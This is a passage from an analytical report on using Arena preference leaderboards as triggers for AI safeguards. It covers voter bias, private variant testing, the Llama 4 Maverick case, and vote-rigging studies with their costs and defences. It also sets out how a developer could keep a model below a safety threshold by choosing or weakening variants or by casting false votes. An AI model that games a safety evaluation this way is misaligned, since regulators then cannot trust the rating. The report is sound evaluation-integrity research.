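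Asking voters directly about trustworthiness does not seem to solve the problem. HUMAINE asked participants which model was better on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and 65 per cent of the answers were ties, compared with 10 per cent when it asked for an overall winner. The models may have been about equally trustworthy, or ordinary conversations may have given people little basis for judging.

Votes can also favour the less capable version of the same model. Scale AI's blog post *SEAL Showdown* reports that GPT-5 ranked 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Other benchmarks suggest that the model performs better with more effort. Without style control, Scale AI found that votes still favoured lower effort, although the published ranks for low and medium were tied.

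To check whether the chat setting was responsible, Scale AI asked people to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with other models. Across 846 battles, GPT-5 still lost most of its comparisons with 11 of 12 opponents. Scale AI acknowledges that OpenAI had designed this version for coding and agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception to the pattern, ranking second with extended thinking and third without it on Scale AI's leaderboard in March 2026.

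### Arena's measure of factual accuracy

In 2026 Arena began checking the accuracy of models' claims separately from votes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes an optional setting on the text and search leaderboards that combines the two. The default text ranking still uses votes alone.

Arena randomly samples battles and extracts the claims that can be verified on the web. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The model whose claims have the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger difference counts as a stronger win. If only one model makes checkable claims, that model ties if they are mostly true and loses if they are mostly false.

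The system then fits a single set of ratings to the votes and the factual comparisons, giving the factual comparisons a weight of 25 per cent. If a model wins 60 per cent of votes against a rival but scores only 45 per cent in the factual comparisons, its combined win rate is about 56 per cent, which reduces its lead from 70 points to 44. A popular model could therefore stay ahead of rivals that are slightly more accurate. Arena says that models which are not factual will be "essentially unable" to reach the top, which may be true of very inaccurate models.

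Arena has checked over 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. On the text leaderboard, answers contained an average of five claims, and 87 per cent of claims were true, or about two false claims for every three answers. Popularity and accuracy had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the top models lost points as the weight on accuracy increased. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily.

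This is strong evidence that votes miss much of what fact-checking measures, but AI systems do the checking. Arena admits that the checks are more pedantic than most people would be. They also skip claims that can't be verified on the web, and the average counts a wrong date as heavily as a dangerous medical error. A model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer, so Arena keeps most of the weight on votes. A safety threshold based on the combined rating would therefore still mainly measure preference, and turning the setting on would change which models reach 1500.

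### When large samples help

People's preferences are the right evidence of ordinary usefulness. Someone who asks for a friendlier email or a clearer explanation can judge the result at least as well as any benchmark can. Style is also part of the product, and Arena argues that rewarding good communication is not a mistake.

Careless voters also do little harm when the sample is large. If one voter in ten clicks at random, a model that should win 60 per cent of battles wins 59 per cent, and its rating lead shrinks from 70 points to 63, but the order of the models stays the same. On compar:IA, the first of the two models won 49.94 per cent of decisive votes, so there is little sign that people there simply click on one side. On Showdown, people with fewer than 20 battles each account for 95.3 per cent of all battles, so a few very active users do not dominate the result. Dishonest voters are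 a different problem because they may all favour the same model.

Honest voters can also share a bias, and collecting more votes does not remove it. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one sounds more confident and wins 53 per cent of battles as a result. After 1,000 votes, its 21-point lead has a margin of error of 22 points, so the lead could be due to chance. After 100,000 votes, the margin is about 2 points and chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the lead still reflects voters' preference for confidence rather than a difference in accuracy.

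### Whose judgement should count?

A single rating also hides disagreements between groups. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, argue that it can systematically misrepresent users who want different things from a model. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows that different groups of votes on Arena can favour opposite models in the same pair. The same study used HUMAINE votes on 15 models, with 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest. An unweighted ranking based on those votes would mostly reflect the largest group.

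A threshold based on preferences has to specify whose preferences count. The "users" in "users prefer it to Claude Opus 4.6" could be Arena's volunteers, a sample of adults weighted to match a census, or software engineers judging code. These groups could disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold without any of them being wrong.

The choice of voters should depend on the danger being assessed. A representative sample of the public might suit a study of persuasion, because the public would be the target. Security specialists would be better judges of code that could support a cyberattack, although even they could not detect an ability that the prompts never brought out.

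A cautious regulator might want to act if any group clearly preferred the new model to the reference. With HUMAINE's 22 groups, this rule would often trigger falsely. If the two models were equally good and the groups were independent, at least one group's 95 per cent interval would show a lead for the new model 43 per cent of the time. HUMAINE's groups overlap, which would lower the figure somewhat, but the regulator would still need to choose the group in advance or require stronger evidence from each group.

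## How developers choose which model versions are rated

Developers choose which versions of their models voters rate. A company often finishes development with several candidates that differ only in their last stages of training. It can test all of them anonymously on Arena and release the one voters like best, so a published rating partly reflects how many candidates the company tried.

### What developers can test in private

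Under Arena's April 2026 policy, a developer can submit an unreleased model as a private variant. Arena gives the model a unique anonymous label, collects at least 1,000 votes, sends the result only to the developer and takes the model off the site. The developer can also withdraw it early. Every company may test several variants of the same model, and the only stated limit is Arena's system capacity.

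Developers have less control once a model is public. Arena will not pause or end the test of a public model, and it publishes the score when the test is complete. If some votes predate the release, Arena marks the score as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. In 2025 LMArena promised a similar label that would stay until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every privately tested model but does not specify how many votes are enough.

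A developer that offers a named model on Arena shortly before its general release faces stricter rules. It must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. The 2026 policy does not describe a technical check that they match. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public and compare its answers, but for a closed model Arena relies largely on the developer's confirmation. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 did not include this early-release route.

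### Why the best of 27 identical models scores too high

Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of one model with a true rating of 1495. Each copy receives about 4,800 decisive votes, which gives its measured rating a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring copy should reach about 1505 by chance, 10 points above its true rating.

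This matters for a score rule set at 1500. A single copy would reach the threshold in about 16 per cent of tests, but at least one of the 27 would reach it 99 per cent of the time. The expected error depends on the number of variants and on how many votes each receives:

| Identical variants tested | Error of the best, about 4,800 votes each | Error of the best, 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
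| 2 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 8 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 11 points | 25 points |

Fresh votes remove this error because the winning copy was only lucky. Its battles after release will on average produce a rating of 1495. If Arena keeps the earlier votes, 4,800 fresh votes halve the error to 5 points, and about 43,000 reduce it to 1 point. If Arena discards them, the selection error disappears immediately, although the new rating has its own margin of error.

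Real variants differ, however. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measurement still has a standard error of 5. The highest measured rating will then be about 22 points above the average. About 18 of those points reflect how much more people like that variant, and the other 4 or 5 are luck. If the variant is rated again using only new votes, it will, on average, lose the points due to luck and keep the rest.

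The remaining 18 points are useful information for somebody choosing a chatbot, since voters do prefer that variant. But the developer may have gained them by changing the tone or layout of the answers, in which case a safeguard trigger based on the rating would respond to a change unrelated to danger. When the developer releases a different version from the one voters rated, fresh votes help only if Arena collects them on the released version.

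### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, according to launch text quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. The rating put that version in second place, but the version of Maverick that people could download was a different model.

After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The downloadable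 version ranked 32nd on 12 April.

LMArena revealed the gap between the two versions by testing the downloadable one separately. More votes on the experimental version would only have confirmed that people liked it. A top-three rule applied at launch would have placed duties on Meta because of a model that the public could not download, and those duties would have lapsed once the rule was applied to the downloadable version. LMArena's statement gives no evidence that the customised version was better at anything besides winning votes.

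Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models at the time and that Meta had correctly labelled the model "Experimental". But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the freely available version. LMArena then promised to update its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations". The 2026 policy now covers this situation for early releases by requiring identical models.

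### How many variants Meta tested

The experimental version was one of many. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To count private variants, they used the battles they had collected from the website. They asked each anonymous model who had made it, and attributed it to a company if its answers consistently named that company.

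"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google between January and March. Reka, a much smaller company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 variants on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. These counts are approximate because they rely on asking models who made them, and the models can be wrong. They also probably overstate how much more Meta usually tests than its competitors, because Meta was preparing a major release at the time. LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its reply.

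The researchers suspect that parallel testing began earlier. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI overtook it on 20 November, and a new Google model regained the lead the next day. A company is unlikely to develop and test a new model within a week, so Google probably had several versions ready. This evidence is indirect but consistent with the later counts.

### What happened when researchers submitted variants

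Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of multiple submissions on the real leaderboard. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them.

The 17-point gap could be due to chance, so it does not show that anything was wrong with the leaderboard. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, which means the ratings of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that could publish only the higher score would still benefit, because with margins this wide, choosing the higher-rated of two identical copies adds about 6 points to the expected rating.

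They then submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well enough in Cohere's internal tests to be candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version, although the true difference could be much smaller. This test is closer to a developer's actual choice, because each version was slightly better on different benchmarks and the developer could use the votes to decide which one to release.

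Testing more private variants also gives a developer more data on what Arena's users ask, which it can use to train its next model. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9 per cent with one variant to 19.4 per cent with three.

### Training on Arena data

To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, each with the same amount of training. Arena conversations made up none of the training data for the first version, 30 per cent for the second and 70 per cent for the third. The rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

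They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o choosing between each version's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

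Between the first version and the third, the win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112 per cent, while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell slightly. If the ArenaHard results came from ordinary battles, the increase would correspond to about 200 rating points. A rule based on such a rating could therefore apply to the third version but not the first.

The gain may reflect a real skill, answering open-ended requests well, which a multiple-choice test does not measure. Human voters might not have rewarded the change as strongly as GPT-4o did. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from comparing existing models and might be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations. However, a determined developer might achieve a larger gain, because the researchers did not try to find the best training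 settings and large companies may have much more Arena data.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's strongest objection was to the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues had claimed, based on a simulation, that private testing could add about 100 points to a rating. LMArena says this figure came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation that instead used real Arena data and identical submissions. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and expects it to shrink towards zero as fresh votes arrive.

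LMArena is probably right about this. The method behind the table above gives about 14 points for the same case, which is reasonably close. The original paper is also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. But 11 points would still matter for a threshold. It would have moved the tenth-placed model in IT之家's October 2026 table from 1494 to 1505, and into third place. LMArena's estimate also assumes at least 3,000 votes, whereas Arena's current minimum is 1,000.

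The two sides disagree about choosing between variants that really differ. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said it was "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are learning to please Arena's voters without making better models. In one case they simulated, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger competitor because it could test several variants and publish the best. Both arguments can be correct, because the variant that is best at winning votes may be no better than the others at anything else.

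LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the results are not evidence of substantially different scores. This is a fair point about the leaderboard's accuracy, but it does not address the advantage developers gain from being able to choose the higher score.

LMArena also denied giving large companies special treatment. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the site could handle. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, since January 2025, two to three times as many as companies such as xAI and OpenAI had tested. This weakens the claim that OpenAI received preferential access, but LMArena gave no such comparison for Meta or Google. It also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers could test multiple variants, so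 smaller developers may not have known that they could.

LMArena dismissed the 112 per cent gain as irrelevant to Chatbot Arena because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge. LMArena is right about this difference, but it did not offer a better estimate. Having Arena's voters rate all three trained models would show whether the gain carries over to Chatbot Arena, but neither side reported such an experiment.

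The main unresolved dispute is about disclosure. LMArena said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, which prevents the company from just reporting its highest score. Willison (2025) objected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that a company can still release whichever variant scored highest and leave the other results unpublished. He wanted each leading model to have a note giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. Singh and colleagues went further and called for a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Arena's 2026 policy still keeps the results private and sets no such limit.

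To interpret a new rating, a regulator would need to know how many versions the company tested. A score of 1502 from a company that tested one version is better evidence of a true rating near 1500 than the same score from a company that tested 27. The regulator could not distinguish these cases using the ranking code and the published votes if the private tests are missing.

### Arena's income and its claim to neutrality

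In September 2025 Arena began selling evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. Customers receive detailed analyses of their models' performance, based on feedback from Arena's users. By December, Arena's annualised revenue (a recent month's income multiplied by twelve) had passed $30 million. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it had reached $100 million by June 2026.

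According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, customers of Arena's commercial service pay based on the number of battles, votes and prompts. So Arena earns more when AI companies buy more testing. Because Sacra is describing the commercial service, its account does not show that Arena charges for private variants on the public site or gives paying customers better ratings.

IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* reports that Arena raised another $200 million on 8 October 2026, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double the January figure. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the investment. Investors who pay that much will expect revenue to keep growing.

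Arena responds to concerns about its independence by saying that it is neutral. When it relaunched its website in May 2025, LMArena promised that it would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". In the October announcement quoted by IT之家, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use and behaves as people expect, and said that it had begun to take on this role.

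Arena has also added a leaderboard for what it calls alignment. The leaderboard measures whether models take actions users did not request, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth.

Arena's conflict of interest would become more serious if ratings had legal consequences. A customer that ranks lower than it hoped on a public leaderboard loses some publicity, but one whose model crosses a safeguard threshold might have to delay a product. Arena's ratings could then cost its own customers a great deal of money. A regulator could reduce the conflict by paying for the tests itself or by requiring Arena to publish every variant's result.

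### If a high score brought new duties

No developer has yet faced a safeguard trigger based on preference ratings, so predictions of how they would respond to one rest on reasoning alone. The main risk is that a company close to the threshold would try to keep its score low.

Selection can lower a rating as easily as it can raise one. If 27 identical copies have a true rating of 1505, the lowest should score about 1495, and there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will score below 1500. Fresh votes would eventually correct the error, but the company might already have released the model without the required safeguards. A company could also choose a variant that is just as capable of causing harm but that voters really do like less, in which case fresh votes would confirm the low rating.

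A developer might instead submit a weaker version than the one it planned to release. The requirement for identical models would forbid this for early releases, but Arena's penalty is to remove the model from the leaderboard until it can be tested again. Removal is a serious penalty for a company that wants publicity, but it could help a company avoid a trigger unless the law treated a missing rating as if the model had crossed the threshold. The right to withdraw a private variant before its test is complete would create the same problem.

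The developer could also submit nothing. Arena could then test the model only after release, through its public weights or a public service. Arena could not test a model that the developer kept for its own staff, so the trigger would miss any danger from internal use.

Commercial pressure would limit this behaviour. In October 2026, lowering a rating from 1505 to 1495 would have moved a model from third place to around ninth, which a company might regret if its competitors advertised their ranks. If reaching the threshold required only a week of extra tests, many developers would probably accept them for a better position. They would have a stronger reason to stay below the threshold if reaching it could delay a release by months, and they could use other benchmarks in their marketing.

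Past ratings would therefore be a poor guide to where to set the threshold, because they come from a period when developers tried to score as high as possible. In the earlier example of 27 variants with real differences, suppose the average true rating is 1500. A company could choose a variant that settled at about 1518 after fresh votes if it wanted a high score, or at about 1482 if it wanted a low one. That 36-point difference is larger than the gap between first and tenth place in October, and both variants could come from the same underlying model.

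## How organised voting can change a ranking

Voters can also change a rating on purpose. Arena protects against this mainly by hiding the models' names until after the vote. A person who wants model A to win but can't recognise its answers will vote against it about as often as for it, so the votes don't help A. If the person can recognise A's answers, they can vote for it whenever it appears.

Voters can often tell which model wrote an answer, because each model has its own habits of wording, length and layout, and because voters choose the request. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested this on 22 models from the leaderboard. They trained a simple classifier on the models' answers to predict which model wrote each one. With well-chosen requests, it identified most target models with more than 95 per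 cent accuracy. Asking a model for its name works less well on Arena, which discards votes when an answer reveals the name.

The test was easier than the real site in one respect, because half of its answers came from the target, while any given model appears in only a small share of Arena's battles. With a 5 per cent error rate, an attacker on Arena would have more false alarms than correct identifications. The mistaken votes would be spread over many other models, so they would probably waste the attacker's effort without preventing the attack from working.

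### What the simulations found

Huang, Nasr and colleagues then added false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million historical votes and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 requests. The simulated attacker voted only after recognising the target:

| Change in rank | Target's existing votes | False votes | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
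| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needed about 60 requests for every useful vote because the target model rarely appeared. Huang, Nasr and colleagues conclude that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions, such as the 1,236 votes needed to move GPT-4o mini from fourth to third.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to promote a model by also rigging votes in battles that don't include it. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the ratings together, so a vote between models B and C can affect the rating of the promoted model, A. If A is just behind B, a false loss for B against C lowers B's rating and may let A pass it. The same vote raises C's rating, which makes A's earlier wins over C count for more.

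In a simulation with about 1.7 million votes and 129 models, an attacker cast 20,000 false votes to raise a target model's rank. Voting only in battles that included the target raised it by about four places on average, while voting in every battle raised it by about ten. Voting in every battle still raised the target by five or six places when it never appeared in any of them. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gains by only about one place.

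In tests by Min and colleagues, hundreds of false votes could be enough for a small gain in ranking, but larger gains took thousands and mostly involved models far from the top, where many ratings are close together. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker could not always identify which model had written a response, the average gain was five places for an attacker with the full voting history and three for one who knew only the published ratings.

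Both studies are simulations. The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August and September 2024 and kept their false votes off the live leaderboard. Their results show how the ratings would change if Arena accepted false votes, but not how many would get past its defences.

### Organised voters can be honest

A group can also favour a model without identifying it or voting dishonestly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated voters who all chose the kind of request that suited the target model, then voted for the better answer. In a dataset of 55 models and about 100,000 votes, this raised models by up to 15 places. Reka Core, for example, rose from 33rd to 18th when the extra requests were in Hungarian. As few as 500 extra battles changed some ranks.

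Hiding the models' names does not prevent this, because the voters do not need to know which model they are helping. Giving each language equal weight would limit this campaign, but the group could choose requests by subject or difficulty instead. When Fleisig and colleagues divided requests by traits such as creativity and mathematics, the largest gain was still 14 places.

Adding copies of models that a target model usually beats raised the target by up to 15 places. Combining the copies with chosen requests raised one target by 45 places. This is the largest effect in any of the studies, but it requires control over which models enter the leaderboard, which Arena can refuse to give.

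Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the Borda count, a voting system that gives candidates points for every rival ranked below them. Bradley–Terry ratings reward models in much the same way. Kiribati has used the Borda count in some elections, and political scientists have documented tactical voting and tactical nominations there. Nauru uses a version that gives much more weight to high rankings, and the same tactics seem to work much less well there. After a similar change to the leaderboard's formula, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.7 to 2.8.

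### How much protection current vote counts give

According to Fleisig and colleagues, the number of false votes needed to change a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest ones. For votes cast directly on one model, that model's own vote count matters most. A new model has few votes, so its rank is easier to change, even on the text board, which has more than 9 million votes in total.

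Suppose a model has *n* votes, split evenly between wins and losses against equally rated opponents. Adding *f* false wins raises its rating by:

400 × log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 2*f*/*n*)

The table applies this to the vote counts of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 4.6 in late November:

| Increase in rating | Model with 4,255 votes | Model with 84,109 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points, the gap between second and third place in October | 37 false wins | 733 |
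| 5 points, enough to go from 1495 to 1500 | 62 | 1,228 |
| 10 points | 126 | 2,492 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that Arena counts every false vote. In the simulation, moving a model from second to first place took 65 requests per useful vote. At that rate, 126 false wins would take about 8,200 requests. A new model would probably need fewer, because Arena can show new models more often.

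Moving a model up one place can take very few votes if it is nearly tied with the model above, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found for honest votes. The number of votes needed to cross a fixed score depends on the model's distance from that score, so an attacker can estimate the number in advance. False votes have less effect as honest ones arrive. The 126 false wins would add only about 1 point once the model had 40,000 votes, but a rule applied at launch would already have taken effect.

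### Money riding on the leaderboard

Prediction markets give people outside the AI industry a financial stake in who ranks first. Traders buy contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, and two large markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, offer contracts on Arena's text ranking. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives the rules for December. Each Kalshi contract names a model and uses the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December, while each Polymarket contract names a company and uses the ranking at noon. Both markets use the ranking with style control off, so the winner may differ from the leader on Arena's default board.

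Polymarket's monthly contracts had a trading volume of $36.3 million in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's October volume was about $97,000. These figures count every trade, so they are much larger than the profit available to any one person. Kalshi's contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per trader on each model. In American derivatives markets, such a level is usually the point at which an exchange may start asking questions, rather than a strict limit.

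Some contracts resemble the hypothetical threshold rules. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* is a market on whether any model will reach a fixed score by the end of 2026, with about $95,000 traded. In a regulatory filing, Kalshi (2024) proposed a contract on the gap in Elo points between the best OpenAI and Google models, and called that gap a "difference in capability". Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026) offers contracts on first place, which give a manipulator a new deadline every week.

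A fixed deadline helps a manipulator because the false votes have to survive only until the market checks the ranking. Under Kalshi's terms, later revisions don't count. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post by the security company Castle, describes a June 2026 case involving a similar contract. A song briefly topped Spotify's daily American chart, and Kalshi paid out on that result. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song to fourth. Nobody has publicly shown that a trader was behind the streams.

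### A motive is not evidence

There is no confirmed case of organised voting changing Arena's ranking. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts. An anonymous person has since claimed online to have rigged the ranking and profited from bets on it. Arena responded that its protections would have filtered out such votes, but neither side published enough to settle the matter. In September 2025, Arena removed votes from users with abnormal patterns, but this doesn't prove there was organised voting, since unusual votes may come from careless or eccentric people.

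Traders can also make money honestly by betting on the leaderboard. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025) describes a day trader who made $10,000 in a few hours that August because others had misread the ranking after GPT-5's launch. A sudden change in a contract's price is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. People with inside knowledge of a launch could also profit without casting any votes. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that market operators caught several insiders this year, though none of the cases it names involved an AI leaderboard.

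The same report describes a 21-year-old man who published invented election polls in August 2026. Many people assumed he wanted to move prediction markets, but Kalshi examined his account and found no bets on the races the polls covered.

The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, however, because a careful campaign would look like ordinary voting, and outsiders can't see the account and network data that might expose it. People have also had less to gain so far from manipulating a preference rating than they could have if a legal threshold depended on it.

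### What defences cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into building the classifier, obtaining accounts and sending requests. They estimate that, without defences, the classifier costs about $440 and makes up almost the whole cost. Defences therefore have to make accounts and requests more expensive.

Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and it worked with the researchers on adding login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to exclude automated programs. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that if Arena also refused repeated requests, an attacker would have to pay about $2.20 per request to prepare new material, or about $18,000 for 8,200 requests. That would make many bets unprofitable. But the estimate may be too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier still worked on requests it had not seen in training.

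Each defence also affects honest voters. People who have to log in may ask different questions, or leave. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest setting a rate limit at the number of requests a typical user makes, but if "typical" means the median, about half of honest users would reach it. Limits work better when accounts are hard to obtain, which usually means asking voters for more personal information.

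Anomaly detection compares a person's votes with the pattern expected from ordinary users. The test that Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose would wrongly flag about one honest voter in a hundred. It caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. To catch the second group, the researchers proposed publishing slightly altered ratings, so that anyone copying them would stand out. Larger alterations made these attackers easier to detect but put more models in the wrong order, which would be unacceptable if a legal duty depended on the published rating.

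Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for unlikely winners. Even when the filter removed every upset in which the favourite had more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, their attack still raised its target model by at least six places. The filter also discards honest votes, because a favourite with a 75 per cent chance of winning should lose a quarter of its battles. If a model had improved, the filter would discard some of the votes that showed it.

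Publishing the full voting history lets outsiders check the ratings, but it can also help attackers. In Min and colleagues' simulation, an attacker with the full history gained five places instead of three. Singh and colleagues warn that Arena may make manipulation easier by telling developers when a private test begins and which alias their model has. Delaying publication would give Arena more time to find false votes, but a safeguard trigger needs a result before or soon after launch.

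*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) calculates how many forged votes a claim such as "A leads B" can withstand, so that a leaderboard could publish this number beside the claim. If A wins 53 per cent of its direct battles with B, a forger who cast 6 per cent of the votes, all for A, could have produced that lead between two equal models. As battles accumulate, the number of forged votes the claim can withstand therefore rises towards 6 per 100 battles. It is lower at first because some of the evidence is needed to rule out chance.

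In Khosravi and Huo's analysis of 1.8 million historical Arena votes, the order of clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the order of the closest pair they show withstood about 200. In simulated attacks with 400 forged votes, ordinary confidence intervals supported a false ordering every time, compared with about 1 per cent of the time for their new method. However, the method needs many battles between the same two models. By their formula, a model that wins 53 per cent of its battles against another could need about 3,000 of them before the method certified any lead. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,255 votes against all opponents combined in late November, so the method would probably be too slow for a close decision at launch.

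### Rivals would want a model to cross the threshold

A company now has little reason to raise a competitor's rating. It would have one if a rating of 1500 triggered safeguards, because pushing a competitor's model from 1495 to 1500 could delay its launch. This would take at least 62 false wins for a new model with 4,255 votes. Delaying a major product by several months could be worth far more than a $25,000 bet. However, a company caught doing this would face legal consequences and damage to its reputation, and its competitor would benefit from the higher rank in the meantime.

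The developer itself might want its model to rank lower, because false votes against the model could keep it below a threshold it should have reached. Such voting would be easier for the developer than for a rival. The developer knows how the model was trained and can keep a record of its answers, so it can recognise them more reliably.

The reference rule would offer only limited protection. The rating of an established reference with 84,109 votes is hard to change, but an attacker could target the new model instead. Counting only direct battles between the two models would leave fewer genuine votes to outweigh the false ones. Adding about 30 false wins to 1,000 direct battles would shift the result by 10 rating points.

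Rivals and developers would both have less reason to cheat if the duty were light. A rule that blocked release for months would need much stronger protection against false votes, and a procedure for reversing a decision if such votes were discovered afterwards.

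## Whether a higher rating indicates a more dangerous model

Even if nobody has manipulated it, a rating is useful as a trigger only if it rises with the abilities that make a model dangerous. Arena does not ask people to vote on those abilities, so a higher rating would indicate more danger only if voters prefer more capable models and more capable models are more dangerous. The link between voter preference and capability holds fairly well across models in general, but it is much weaker among the top-rated models, where a threshold would apply.

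### Ratings and general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared chat models' Arena ratings with their general ability. They combined 26 models' results on 12 benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, into one capabilities score per model. This score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models, in this case about 71 per cent.

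The rank correlation between this score and the Arena rating was 0.62. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so Arena followed general ability almost as closely as an ordinary benchmark did. MT-bench, in which an AI judge scores the answers, had a higher correlation with the score, at 0.79. Arena ratings also had a correlation of about 0.62 with training compute.

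Ren and colleagues meant this as a criticism. Researchers often treat human preference as a measure of how well a model is aligned with people's goals, so a developer could raise its score just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. This is a reason not to use a high rating as a release gate, though it supports using one as a trigger.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used Arena ratings to predict results on other tests. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted an S-shaped curve to the earlier ones and used it to predict how later ones would score on six benchmarks. They repeated this with three other predictors:

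| Predictor | Typical error in the predicted score |
|---|---|
| General score from the other benchmarks | 6.8 percentage points |
| Arena rating | 8.0 |
| Training computation | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

The rating outperformed training compute, which supports trying it as an alternative to a compute threshold. It also explained 74 per cent of the variation in the general score.

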